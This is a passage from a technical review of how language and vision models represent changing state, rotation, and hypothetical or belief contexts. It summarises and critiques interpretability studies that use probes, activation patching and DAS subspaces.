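| boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; remove the pill from box 0; what is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| remove the peach from box 1; put the peach in box 0; what is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the errors on the first two texts. The first text is a slightly unfair test, because the thing to be removed isn't there. The larger model's 1% in the last row is hard to explain with a global remove tag alone, so that model probably also uses the order of the operations or the boxes named in them.

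### Combining changes before applying them

A model could also combine the changes before applying them to anything. Suppose the contents of box A go to box B, and the contents of box B then go to box C. Whatever was in A is now in C, and we can work this out without knowing what it was.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this method in small models trained to follow 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, so a token's representation in layer *l* covered up to 2<sup>*l*</sup> rearrangements. Seven layers are then enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, whereas processing them one by one would require 100 layers. Results from both patching and probing fitted this pattern. For example,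 the share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Some models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the slower method to choose among the rest. These models generalised less well to longer sequences.

These results favour rewriting, because the current state is available at every token before any question is asked. But the model was trained to output the state at every token, so the experiment shows only that transformers can keep a running state. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether they do so when reading ordinary text. Tang and colleagues suspect that a running state is less useful to models when the text names each object that is moved.

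### Where accuracy falls

The rearrangement models were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. Accuracy declined more gradually in the box task. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91% of the time after one operation on the box in question, 72% after three and 57% after seven. Tags may explain part of this decline in CodeLlama-13B, where the signal at the box's token became steadily harder to read with each operation, while the remove tag on the object, which the model actually uses, stayed fairly stable.

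Much stronger models also fail when a property changes enough times. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on lists that repeatedly assign new values to 46 categories. For example, "visual art" might be impressionism first and baroque later. When asked for the latest value, the models' average accuracy fell from 94% with 3 assignments per category to 3% with 300. When asked for the first value, their accuracy was still 96% with 50 assignments and 25% with 300. Both questions used the same lists, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

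More than half of the errors on the latest value were earlier values of the same category, as we'd expect if a model keeps every assignment and picks the wrong one. But a model that updates its record could make the same errors if it failed to use that record, because the old values are still in the text. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the preference for early values to the transformer's attention. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because Claude 4.5 Opus did almost as well on the latest value (170) as on the first (178), on a combined scale with a maximum of about 188.

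The two studies of repeated updates differ on which old values intrude. According to *Unable to Forget* (2025), errors first cluster around the latest assignment and spread to much earlier ones as updates accumulate. Chattaraj and Raj found that intruding values came mostly from the start of the list when there were three assignments, and from closer to the middle when there were more.

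## Which geometry makes rotation and movement easy to compute

Putting a key in another box replaces one binding with another, but when an object slides or turns, a network that predicts the result must compute the new position or orientation from the old one. How hard this is depends on how the network encodes position and orientation. Suppose we store a point on a map by its distance and direction from the centre. Turning the map by 30° adds 30° to the direction, but shifting it east changes both numbers in a complicated way. If we instead store how far east and how far north the point lies, the shift takes one addition and the turn takes four multiplications. Both codes contain the same information, so a sufficiently flexible probe would read the position equally well from either.

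### Equivariance

A representation *f* is equivariant if each change *g* to the input *x* changes the representation by a corresponding known operation ρ(*g*):

*f*(*g* · *x*) = ρ(*g*) *f*(*x*).

If *g* turns a picture by 30°, ρ(*g*) converts the activations for the original picture into those for the turned one, so a network that can apply ρ(*g*) doesn't need the turned picture as input. A representation is invariant if ρ(*g*) does nothing, so *f*(*g* · *x*) = *f*(*x*). An invariant representation lets a network recognise a mug from any side but contains no information about which way the handle points.

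Any network that gives every picture its own activation vector satisfies the equivariance formula, since ρ(*g*) could be a lookup table that lists the right result for each vector. Equivariance is useful when ρ(*g*) is simple and the same for all objects, such as one matrix for each angle, because the network can then rotate objects that never appeared rotated in its training data.

The operation also has to suit the change. Adding a fixed vector can swap two tags or translate cells from one domain to another, but it can't represent a rotation. If a quarter turn added the vector *v*, four quarter turns would add 4*v*, but four quarter turns bring an object back to where it started, so *v* would have to be zero. Multiplying by a matrix avoids this problem.

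For example, suppose a network represents one corner of a red square by the four numbers (1, 0, 1, 0). The first two are the corner's coordinates relative to the centre of the square, and the last two are its colour, with red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1). Turning the square by an angle θ changes the activation like this:

(*x*, *y*, colour) → (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ, colour).

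A turn of 45° moves the corner from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves it red. A single matrix does this, with a rotation block for the coordinates and an identity block for the colour. The same matrix works for any corner of any colour. If the network had an unrelated vector for each combination of colour and orientation, it would have to learn the turn separately for every colour.

### Phase codes for position

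A phase is a place on a circle, like the direction of a clock hand. A phase code represents a position *x* by several hands that turn at different speeds as *x* increases. We can write each hand as a complex number of length 1:

*z*(*x*) = (e<sup>iω₁*x*</sup>, e<sup>iω₂*x*</sup>, …, e<sup>iωₙ*x*</sup>),

where each ω sets the speed of one hand. Multiplying two such numbers adds their phases, since e<sup>iω*x*</sup> × e<sup>iω*d*</sup> = e<sup>iω(*x*+*d*)</sup>. If we multiply the vectors entry by entry, then

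*z*(*x*) ∘ *z*(*d*) = *z*(*x* + *d*).

A displacement *d* therefore has the same kind of vector as a position, and moving an object takes a single multiplication.

Whole-number positions can be represented with two clocks, one with three hours and one with five. At position 4, the first clock shows 1 and the second shows 4. Moving 3 steps adds 0 to the first clock and 3 to the second, which gives 1 and 7. On a five-hour clock, 7 is the same as 2, so the result is 1 and 2, which is how the clocks represent position 7. The addition requires no carrying between clocks, and together the two clocks distinguish 15 positions. A third clock with seven hours would raise this to 105. Mathematicians call this way of representing numbers a residue number system.

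Rats may use something similar. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced places as the rat walks, and different groups of cells have different spacings. *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* proposed that grid cells represent position in a numeral system suited to addition and shifts.

*Binding in hippocampal-entorhinal circuits enables compositionality in cognitive maps* (Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to model both regions. In the model, each group of grid cells represents one residue as a long vector of phases, and multiplying these vectors gives a single vector for the position. The same multiplication can bind a position to a context, such as a particular room, or shift it when the animal moves. Holographic reduced representations also bind by this multiplication when we write them in terms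 of frequencies.

LLaMA and Pythia use a phase code for token positions. They rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so position affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between their tokens.

### Changing one object and leaving the other

To rotate a red square without changing a blue circle, a network needs more than an equivariant code. It must also keep location and orientation separate from identity and apply the rotation only to the square.

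Consider moving first. Suppose the square is at position 2 and the circle at position 5, and a network represents the scene by a sum of products:

*S* = square ⊗ *z*(2) + circle ⊗ *z*(5).

With square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1), this is a matrix with *z*(2) in the first row and *z*(5) in the second. Multiplying both rows by *z*(3) moves both objects, as if the viewer had stepped to the side. To move only the square, the network has to multiply the first row by *z*(3) and leave the second unchanged. Both rows then contain *z*(5), but the code still distinguishes the objects because each identity has its own row. If the code tagged objects by location instead, it would mix them up.

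Turning works the same way. If the embedding of a scene is *u*(square) + *u*(circle), applying ρ(*g*) to it turns both objects. Turning only the square means adding

ρ(*g*) *u*(square) − *u*(square),

so the network first has to isolate the square's contribution. That may be difficult in practice, as Uselis and colleagues found when they edited CLIP's embeddings of scenes whose objects shared a colour or a shape.

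A transformer with separate tokens for the square and the circle has an easier task. But it applies the same weights to every token, so it needs a signal that marks which tokens to rotate. The position IDs in vision-language models could be this signal, although the experiments on them only tested whether the models use them to retrieve features.

### Mental rotation in people

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pictures of two unfamiliar objects made of cubes and asked whether they were the same object or mirror images. The average response time grew in proportion to the angle between the objects' orientations, and rotations in depth took no longer than rotations within the picture. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people mentally rotate one of the objects at about 60° per second.

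Response times alone can't prove this, since a comparison might take longer at large angles for some other reason. A 1976 experiment by Lynn Cooper is more convincing. She asked people to imagine a shape turning at a given speed, then showed them a test shape partway through. They responded quickly if the test shape appeared in the orientation the imagined shape should have reached by then, and more slowly the further it was from that orientation. The imagined shape seems to have passed through intermediate orientations, as we'd expect if people carry out the rotation.

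### A network that rotates a three-dimensional grid

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built what they describe as the first neural model of how people do mental rotation. They first had 19 people compare pairs of objects in virtual reality, though the analysis left out four participants who were unusually slow. Each object was made of ten cubes, and the two objects differed by 0°, 60°, 120° or 180° around the vertical axis. In one condition people could only look, and in the other they could turn one object with a thumbstick, though it disappeared while it was turning.

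People using the thumbstick made 1.05 turns on average before answering. They usually stopped within 45° of the other object's orientation, without aligning the two exactly. Turning took longer at larger angles, but the time before the first turn and after the last one stayed about the same. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that people describe an object in a way that stays the same within a quarter of the circle, and rotate it only until both objects are in the same quarter. The thumbstick results are only indirect evidence for this, because people may rotate objects differently in their heads.

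The model has three parts, which Khazoum and colleagues trained separately:

1. An encoder turns a picture into a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells, each containing 64 numbers. In training, it receives two views of the same object, the model rotates the grid from each view to match the other, and a decoder has to reconstruct the other picture from it.
2. A transformer converts the grid into a description of the object as nine steps from one cube to the next, each of them up, down, left, right, forward or back. It learned this from 201,600 examples with the correct descriptions.
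3. A small network compares the descriptions of the two objects. If they are in the same quarter, it answers "same" or "mirror image". Otherwise it chooses a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn. It trained on 38,400 pairs of views.

When the third part chooses a turn, the model rotates one object's grid and repeats the second and third steps. Each cell's place in the grid represents a location, and its 64 numbers represent what is there. The model rotates the grid by moving each cell's contents to a new place and interpolating between cells. This keeps location and content separate, which is necessary for rotating an object with little computation.

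On objects that were not in the training data, the model was right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for people who could only look and 95% for those with the thumbstick. It also made about as many turns as people did. But the number of turns follows almost entirely from dividing the circle into quarters. Two views 60° apart fall into different quarters two thirds of the time, and views at least 90° apart always do:

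| Angle between the objects | Share of pairs in different quarters | Average turns by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 1 | 1.03 |
| 180° | 1 | 1.03 |

If each turn takes the same time, the model predicts that response times rise up to 120° and then stay level, but they kept rising for people who could only look. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that larger turns may take longer in the brain, which the model doesn't include. The model also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means two sets of errors overlap only by chance and 1 means they coincide, the model scored 0.01 and 0.08 against two groups of participants, while the groups scored 0.16 against each other.

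To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed or simplified them:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| full model | 96.1% |
| never rotates, three-layer comparison | 97.0% |
| rotates, one-layer comparison | 96.1% |
| never rotates, one-layer comparison | 86.2% |
| a fixed random layer instead of the descriptions | 38.5% |
| ordinary image networks, new objects | about 50% (chance) |

The second row shows that the model doesn't need to rotate anything to solve the task. A large enough comparison network can learn which descriptions belong to the same object. Rotating helps only when the comparison network is very small, because aligned objects are easier to compare.

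The researchers programmed the rotation into the model, so training only taught the encoder to produce grids that give the right picture when rotated. The researchers only speculate about how neurons might carry out the rotation. Each object comes in its own picture and has its own grid, so the model can turn one object without affecting the other, but it never has to find an object in a scene. It also works only on the one family of shapes it trained on.

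### Matching two views without rotating either

A network can often tell a rotated object from its mirror image without rotating anything. Take an L with its corner at the origin, its long arm ending at (0, 2) and its short arm ending at (1, 0). For arms ending at (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the number *ad* − *bc* is the same at every angle and changes sign when we mirror the letter:

- original: 0 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2
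- turned by 90°, with arms ending at (−2, 0) and (0, 1): −2 × 1 − 0 × 0 = −2
- mirrored, with arms ending at (0, 2) and (−1, 0): 0 × 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2

A network that computes this number for both letters only has to compare the signs. The number is invariant to rotation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network represents the letters' orientation. The same approach works for solid objects if the network can infer their depth from the picture.

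This matters for the tests that Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) ran in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. They averaged the activations of all patches at each layer of pretrained image encoders in three sizes. They then trained a small classifier to decide from two such averages whether the second picture showed the same thing rotated or a mirrored version. The pictures showed block figures like Shepard and Metzler's, strings of characters, or tables with several pieces of fruit, with 20,000 pairs for each variant.

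The supervised ViT, which had learned to name what is in an image, generally did worst. Mason and colleagues suggest that learning categories encourages a network to discard information about pose. CLIP did well throughout, especially on text. DINOv3 did about as well on text, although it was trained without captions. MAE, which had learned to fill in hidden patches, failed at every layer.

Most encoders did best in their middle layers and lost much of the information by the last one. When the block figures could differ in both height and direction of view, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success, around layer 18. Accuracy fell as the angle between the block figures grew, and as the pieces of fruit hid more of each other. The paper compares the effect of angle to people's response times, but views further apart also share fewer visible surfaces, so a classifier that only matched shared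 features would also do worse at large angles.

Khazoum and colleagues found that a similar approach failed on new objects, even when the objects differed only by a rotation around the vertical axis. This may be because they trained the whole network on about 2,000 pairs, whereas Mason and colleagues used pretrained encoders and trained the classifier on about 16,000.

Mason and colleagues also rotated a block figure through a full circle and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In a layer that supported the task, the points formed a smooth loop ordered by angle, while an earlier layer showed no such structure. They treat this as a sign of equivariance, but any code that changes smoothly with the angle traces a closed loop, because the figure ends up where it started. Showing that this code makes rotation easy to compute would require finding an operation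 that moves one object's activations around its loop and works equally well on new objects.

### Vision-language models and rotated letters

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested people and vision-language models on rotated letters, asking whether two letters were the same or mirror images. It argues that the models lack visual serial processing, the ability to work on an image in several successive steps.

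| | All angles | 90° to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| people | 80% | 75% |
| models answering directly | 57% | 48% |
| models told to write out their reasoning | 57% | 47% |
| models trained to reason | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-o3 with image tools | not tested | 89% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tool result comes from only about 100 trials. Across angles up to 90°, the models were less accurate at the angles where people took longer (*r* = −0.88). This correlation is based on ten angles, and any two measures that get worse as the angle grows could produce it.

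The stronger evidence is that o3 became more accurate than people when it could use tools to rotate and crop the images, while writing out their reasoning hardly helped the models. The models therefore seem to have trouble rotating the images internally, although o3 may also have used its tools to compare the letters.

Budny and colleagues found a similar pattern in counting, so they propose a shared limitation. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), however, rotation and counting look like largely separate skills. For people and four of the eight models, success at rotating by 90° correlated with success at rotating by 180°, but only weakly with success at counting. Accuracy on the 90° task ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model.

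### Predicting a view that the model has not seen

A model can't solve a rotation task by matching if it sees only one view. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed models a picture of a short string and asked what it would read upside down. For example, 168 becomes 891, because each character turns and the order reverses. Six of the nine models, all small and open, read over 93% of the strings correctly both before and after rotation. But when they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated string, the best model was right 6% of the time. Some of its correct answers may have come from copying, since strings like 69 stay the same upside down.

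Most of the models also failed when they received the string as text, so vision can't be the only problem. They may not know or apply the rule for rotating characters and reversing their order. In another test, the models saw a picture and had to choose its upside-down version from four candidates. They scored between 18% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. So the models can't reliably match rotated pictures either, even though trained classifiers can do so using the activations of some image encoders.

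Wang and colleagues then examined Qwen3.5-VL-9B. When it had to predict the rotated string, its activations were closer to those from reading a picture of the rotated string than to those from predicting it from text. But in the last layers, the original string scored higher than the rotated one. They conclude that the model partly forms the rotated view but doesn't use it in the answer. The first half of this conclusion is doubtful because the closest comparison case also included a picture and a prompt about a 180° rotation, which could explain the similarity. Comparing the activations with those for a different rotated string would show whether they contain the correct string.

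*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests rotation in language alone. A text might describe someone who sees a plant, turns left by 90° and sees a bin, then turns right by 90°, and the model has to say what the person sees now. A phase code would make this easy. The starting direction is 1, the left turn multiplies it by i, and the right turn multiplies it by −i. Since i × (−i) = 1, the person is facing the plant again. The model would also have to bind each object to the direction in which it appeared, using the direction as a tag.

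People answered every question correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 70% of the time when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first, so writing out the steps helps much more here than with rotated letters. Linear probes could read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers. They were much worse at reading which way the person was facing afterwards, which requires combining the turns. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this information built up over the first 20 layers and then declined. The attention heads that most influenced the answer were mainly in the later layers.

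Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to bind the direction to the object seen there. But the probes did poorly on the direction itself, so the models may not have computed it properly. Fine-tuning only the 32 most influential heads raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49% to 79%, compared with 96% for fine-tuning the whole model. The information reaching those heads was therefore enough for many more correct answers. It may have included the final direction, or just the list of turns, which the heads learned to combine. To separate these explanations, one could rotate the direction by 90° in the model's activations and check whether the model's answer changes to the object a quarter turn further round.

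## How hypothetical values are kept apart from actual ones

A hypothetical, unlike a change, gives an object a second value while the first remains true. After reading "In reality, the cup is blue. If things were different, the cup would be green", a model should say that the cup is blue, but would be green if things were different. Both colours belong to the same cup, so matching tags on the cup and its colour are not enough. The model also has to keep track of the context in which each colour holds. We can call these contexts discourse spaces. They include reality, and can also include a painting, a dream, the past or someone's belief.

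The model might store a hypothetical green with a different code from an actual green. Or it might store every green in the same way and use the question to select the context. Both possibilities require something stored with the colours to indicate which is actual and which is hypothetical. The difference is whether that indication is part of the colour's own code. If it is, an edit that changes actual colours should not work on hypothetical ones.

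### One operation or several kinds of logic

Linguists disagree about how much these contexts have in common. Formal semantics, which uses logic to describe meaning, analyses many of them with possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. *Introduction to Semantics* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) treats the content of Emma's belief that there is a monster under her bed as a set of worlds. On the standard analysis, "Emma thinks there is a monster under her bed" is true if there is a monster under her bed in every world compatible with her beliefs. A hypothetical concerns worlds in which its condition holds, while tense changes the time at which a sentence has to be true.

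Belief can also distinguish between contents that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible world, but a child may believe only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls concepts that draw such distinctions hyperintensional.

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier, in *Mental Spaces*, treats all these contexts as the result of one operation, which opens a new mental space and links it to the previous one. Words that trigger this operation, like "if", "maybe" and "Max believes", are called space builders. The same scene, such as someone climbing Mount Rainier in 2001, can be a memory, a counterfactual, a belief, a picture or an episode in a novel. Objects in the new space have counterparts in the old one and keep their counterparts' properties unless the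 text contradicts them. For example, if a real blue cup has a handle, a hypothetical green version of it has one too.

A description that fits someone in reality can also be used to report another person's beliefs about them. Suppose Ursula meets James Bond, the top British spy, who introduces himself as a tea importer called Grey, and she finds him handsome. We can say that Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome, even though she doesn't know he is a spy. Fauconnier argues that the ambiguity in such sentences also arises with films, times and counterfactuals, so it isn't specific to belief. Logicians have usually treated it as a special feature of verbs like "think" and "hope".

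The two approaches partly overlap, because formal semantics also uses the same tools for different contexts. Perry (1998), in *Semantics, possible worlds*, lists conditionals, tense, obligation and reports of what people think among the applications of possible-worlds semantics. A single mechanism for all these contexts in a language model would therefore resemble Fauconnier's theory but would not refute formal semantics. Three researchers looked for such a mechanism in two papers from July 2026, one on belief and one on a wider range of contexts.

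### The stored colour

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies belief using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. Each text ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Models usually complete the last version with the real colour. Models without instruction tuning tend to repeat the most recent colour, so their prompts also include a few worked examples in different wording.

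The researchers used DAS to find a subspace at the colour word that controls the answer about Anna's belief. They then swapped the same subspace between texts that ask about reality, and also tested a subspace learned from reality questions on belief questions. Both subspaces kept most of their effect on the other kind of question, averaging 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. Neither should have worked on the other's questions if belief and reality had separate codes for colour. The paper's headline range of 89% to 95% leaves out the OLMo average. The result was similar at five depths in a smaller Qwen model, and with materials instead of colours.

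Steele and colleagues call this subspace the value slot, because it holds the value whatever the context. They also compared stated values with values that the model has to work out. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace learned from stated beliefs kept 74% of its effect on beliefs that follow from what a character saw, and a subspace learned from those inferred beliefs kept 79% of its effect on stated ones. In their paper on other contexts, the corresponding figures were 33% and 86% for hypotheticals, and 64% and 51% for paintings. The imbalance for hypotheticals disappeared in a Mistral model, so it probably isn't a general feature of hypotheticals.

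It's not very surprising that "blue" has much the same code in both sentences, since it is the same word. On the tag account, its activation would be the sum of a content vector and a tag. A search for directions that change the colour would find the content vector and ignore the tag. The slot result therefore shows that any tag is separate from the colour's code, but it doesn't rule out a tag.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe could tell from the activation at the colour word whether the sentence was about belief or reality, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The word "believes" comes earlier in the sentence, so the model can easily pick up this information and may not use it to answer. We could test this by exchanging only the information about belief or reality between "blue" and "red", as Feng and Steinhardt did with tags. If the model then said that Anna thinks the cup is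 red instead of blue, that would show that it uses this information. Steele and colleagues didn't run this test.

### The router at the question

Instead, they edited the question. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, the cup is really red, and the text ends with "The cup is". The model would normally answer "red". Before it does, the experimenters replace a small part of its activation at the final token with the same part from another text, in which Ben believes that a plate is green. Three answers are then informative:

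- "Red" would mean that the copied part has no influence on the answer.
- "Green" would mean that it contained Ben's colour.
- "Blue" would mean that it contained no colour, only a signal to read out what someone believes.

In every case, the model gave the equivalent of "blue". The reverse edit also worked, as a text about reality made the model answer questions about belief with the real colour. Steele and colleagues call the subspace that selects the context a router. Belief and reality have different routers, which point in nearly unrelated directions. Using one in place of the other produced at most 16% of the effect in the three main models.

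A further experiment tested whether the models use these routers in ordinary processing by removing them without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. The belief router also worked when the text said that someone "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes", though this was tested in only one model.

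In one control, copying the belief router into a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers. Steele and colleagues traced this to donor activations that were slightly unusual for such questions. The control was uninformative on Mistral because copying a random subspace disrupted answers about as much. The 7B Qwen models answered accurately enough for the value-slot test on only one of five sets of texts, while the 14B model did so on all five.

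### Nine kinds of context

The second paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the idea beyond belief. Its texts again gave an object one colour in reality and another in a different context, which was a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility ("Possibly, …") or something a person had said. The text then mentioned the object again, as in "Consider the cup." The main experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

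Linear probes on Qwen's activation at this last mention identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painting's colour 94% of the time. Across all nine contexts, probes identified the alternative colour with 89% to 95% accuracy. A random guess among the four possible colours would be right 25% of the time, but a probe that could tell only which two colours were in the text would be right half the time, so 50% is the fairer baseline. When each context came in four different wordings, accuracy was 69% to 84% for the alternative colour and 55% to 89% for the real one. The lowest of these figures, 55%, is barely above the 50% baseline.

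The activation also contains colours that don't belong to the cup. When the text described a second object, the cup's colours were only 7 to 9 percentage points easier to read at "cup" than the other object's. After about 16 sentences of filler, the advantage was gone. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model fetches the cup's colours from the original sentences when needed, rather than carrying a lasting record of them forward.

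The information about context is more abstract. In one test, the texts described properties such as hair, wealth and height, but no colours. A direction that separated "in reality" from "in the movie" for some of these properties also separated them for others, with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia, so it can't be a code for particular colours. The activation for an object in a context was also close to the sum of one vector for the object and another for the context, which accounted for 92% to 95% of the variance.

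To see what controls the answer, the researchers copied parts of the activation from a text about a painting into Qwen2.5-3B:

| Part copied | Answers with the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| one random direction | 58% |
| average difference between painting and reality | 58% |
| one learned direction | 88% |
| two learned directions | 97% |
| four learned directions | 100% |

One learned direction was enough to reach 100% in Pythia and Falcon3, compared with 58% and 70% for a random direction, though each figure comes from a single training run. A subspace of four or fewer dimensions was therefore enough in all three models.

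The control's 58% is very high, since one random direction should contain only a tiny part of an activation. Steele and colleagues attribute it to the painting's colour leaking from the donor text. Only the 42 points above the control can count as an effect of the learned subspace.

### From a hypothetical to a belief

If all these contexts share a router, a subspace learned from one should also work on another. Going from a hypothetical to a belief, the test runs like this:

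1. DAS learns eight directions from texts in which a cup is blue in reality and would be green if things were different. Copying the activation's component along these directions makes the model answer "green".
2. The experimenters keep the directions fixed and turn to a text in which a flower is really red, but Alice believes it is brown.
3. They copy the component along the same eight directions from a text about a belief. If hypotheticals and beliefs have separate routers, the answer should stay "red". If they share one, it should change to "brown".

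To compare models, Steele and colleagues calculated a transfer index,

(success across contexts − success with random directions) / (success within one context − success with random directions).

The index is 0 if the learned directions work no better than random ones and 1 if they work as well as in their original context. For Qwen, the learned directions succeeded about 83% of the time across contexts and 100% within one. If random directions succeed 37% of the time, which is within the reported range, the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73.

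| | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-2.8b | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| success within one kind of context | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| success across kinds | 81–85% | 92% | 79–84% |
| transfer index | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| lowest and highest of three runs | 0.67–0.78 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.66–0.74 |
| transfer index with four directions | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The researchers decided in advance to treat an index of at least 0.7 as a sign of a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, but the lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon3 fall below it. Subspaces learned from paintings transferred less well than the others. The full set of transfers covered five kinds of context rather than nine, though a subspace learned from contexts about the past also worked on contexts about the future 81% to 90% of the time.

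This is transfer of a router only if the eight directions carry a signal that selects a context. If they carried a colour instead, they would transfer just as well, because the value slot works the same way in belief and reality. In the main tests, the donor's colour seems to have been the colour that counted as a success. Steele and colleagues also ran a control in which the two colours differed. The model then mostly gave the colour from its own text, and gave the donor's colour at most 13% of the time. But they describe this control only for paintings, not for transfer from one kind of context to another.

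There are other reasons to suspect that some of the transfer involves colours. In Qwen, the edit was at layer 34, after the attention heads in layers 31 to 33 that contribute most to writing colours to the output. Pythia had the highest transfer index, but in a separate test it was no better than chance at giving an object's colour in a particular context. It's hard to see how a model could have such a reliable router and be unable to use it. This paper also studies transfer to beliefs in Qwen2.5-3B, which, according to the belief paper, could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality.

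Even if the directions do select a context, they might not distinguish one non-actual context from another. Each text contains only reality and one alternative, so a signal meaning "not reality" would work for hypotheticals, beliefs and paintings alike. A better test would use a text in which the cup is blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Alice's mind. If a router learned from texts about beliefs picked out red rather than green, it would have to contain more than "not reality". Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether two non-actual contexts have separate routers in this sense.

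Some differences between contexts remain. The researchers sorted the nine contexts into four groups: reports of what people think or say, hypotheticals and possibilities, times, and fictions. Probes for context transferred much better within these groups (89% to 92%) than between them (53% to 76%). Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from the other groups, which they take as support for Fauconnier.

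But formal semantics sets belief apart by which descriptions can replace each other, as with Ursula's spy, and none of the texts describes anything in two ways. The texts also don't test Fauconnier's claim that properties carry over by default. To test it, one could write that the real cup is full and then ask whether the hypothetical green one is full too.

### Contexts inside contexts

Some sentences put one context inside another. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, which may differ from what Alice believes now. To answer questions about her past and current beliefs, a model could reuse its code for the colour, its router, both or neither. Steele and colleagues tested this by learning subspaces for the nested context and applying them to the simpler one it builds on, and vice versa. In the table, 1 means that a subspace works as well in the other context as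 in its own.

| Nested context | Transfer of the value slot | Transfer of the router |
|---|---|---|
| past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.00–0.02 |
| painting within a belief | 0.97 | 0.00–0.02 |

In all four cases, the contexts share a value slot but not a router. The researchers conclude that the model creates a new router for each context it builds. These experiments needed larger models, mostly instruction-tuned, because smaller ones could not answer the questions reliably. The researchers also had to rewrite the prompt about a painting of a photograph before the model's answers were accurate enough to analyse.

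The same pattern appeared for beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for simple beliefs kept 90% of its effect on nested ones, and Qwen2.5-14B had separate routers for simple and nested beliefs. This evidence is preliminary because each result comes from a single model.

A past belief and a present belief both differ from reality, so a router that signals only "not reality" could not distinguish them. The model may combine a general signal like this with more specific ones. That would reconcile the zeros in the table with the high transfer between simple contexts. It would also fit the geometry, where one shared direction accounts for about 40% of the variation in how contexts differ from reality. But the simple contexts were tested in 3B models and the nested ones mostly in larger models, so the two sets of results may reflect different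 mechanisms.

The zeros also depend on how DAS learned the routers. When trained to separate past from present belief, DAS learns what distinguishes them and can leave out what they share. As Steele and colleagues point out, the results therefore don't show whether the router for a past belief is built from parts for "past" and "belief". One could test this by combining the routers for a simple past and a simple belief and checking whether the result selects the past belief.

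The models handled negated beliefs, reports of past speech and several other constructions almost perfectly, but they often failed on "might believe". When a text said that someone believes the cup is red and might believe it is blue, they often gave red for both. Accuracy on the possible belief ranged from 4% to 62% across models. "Possibly, the cup is blue" did not cause this problem for the probes. Fauconnier counts "maybe" as an ordinary space builder.

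The failure may come more from the sentences than from the models. If we already know that someone believes the cup is red, it is odd to add that they might believe it is blue, because "might" usually means we don't know. A person could reasonably answer "red" too. Testing people on the same texts would show whether the models are making a mistake.

### The colour a model reports and the colour it uses

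Keeping a hypothetical apart from reality is useful mainly if the model can draw conclusions within it. Steele and colleagues tested whether the value that a model reports is also the one it reasons with, though their texts for this test contained only one context. A rule assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The model reads the colour of an object and then has to give either the colour or the person. The researchers learned one subspace that controls the colour in the answer and another that controls the person, then measured the effect of each on both answers:

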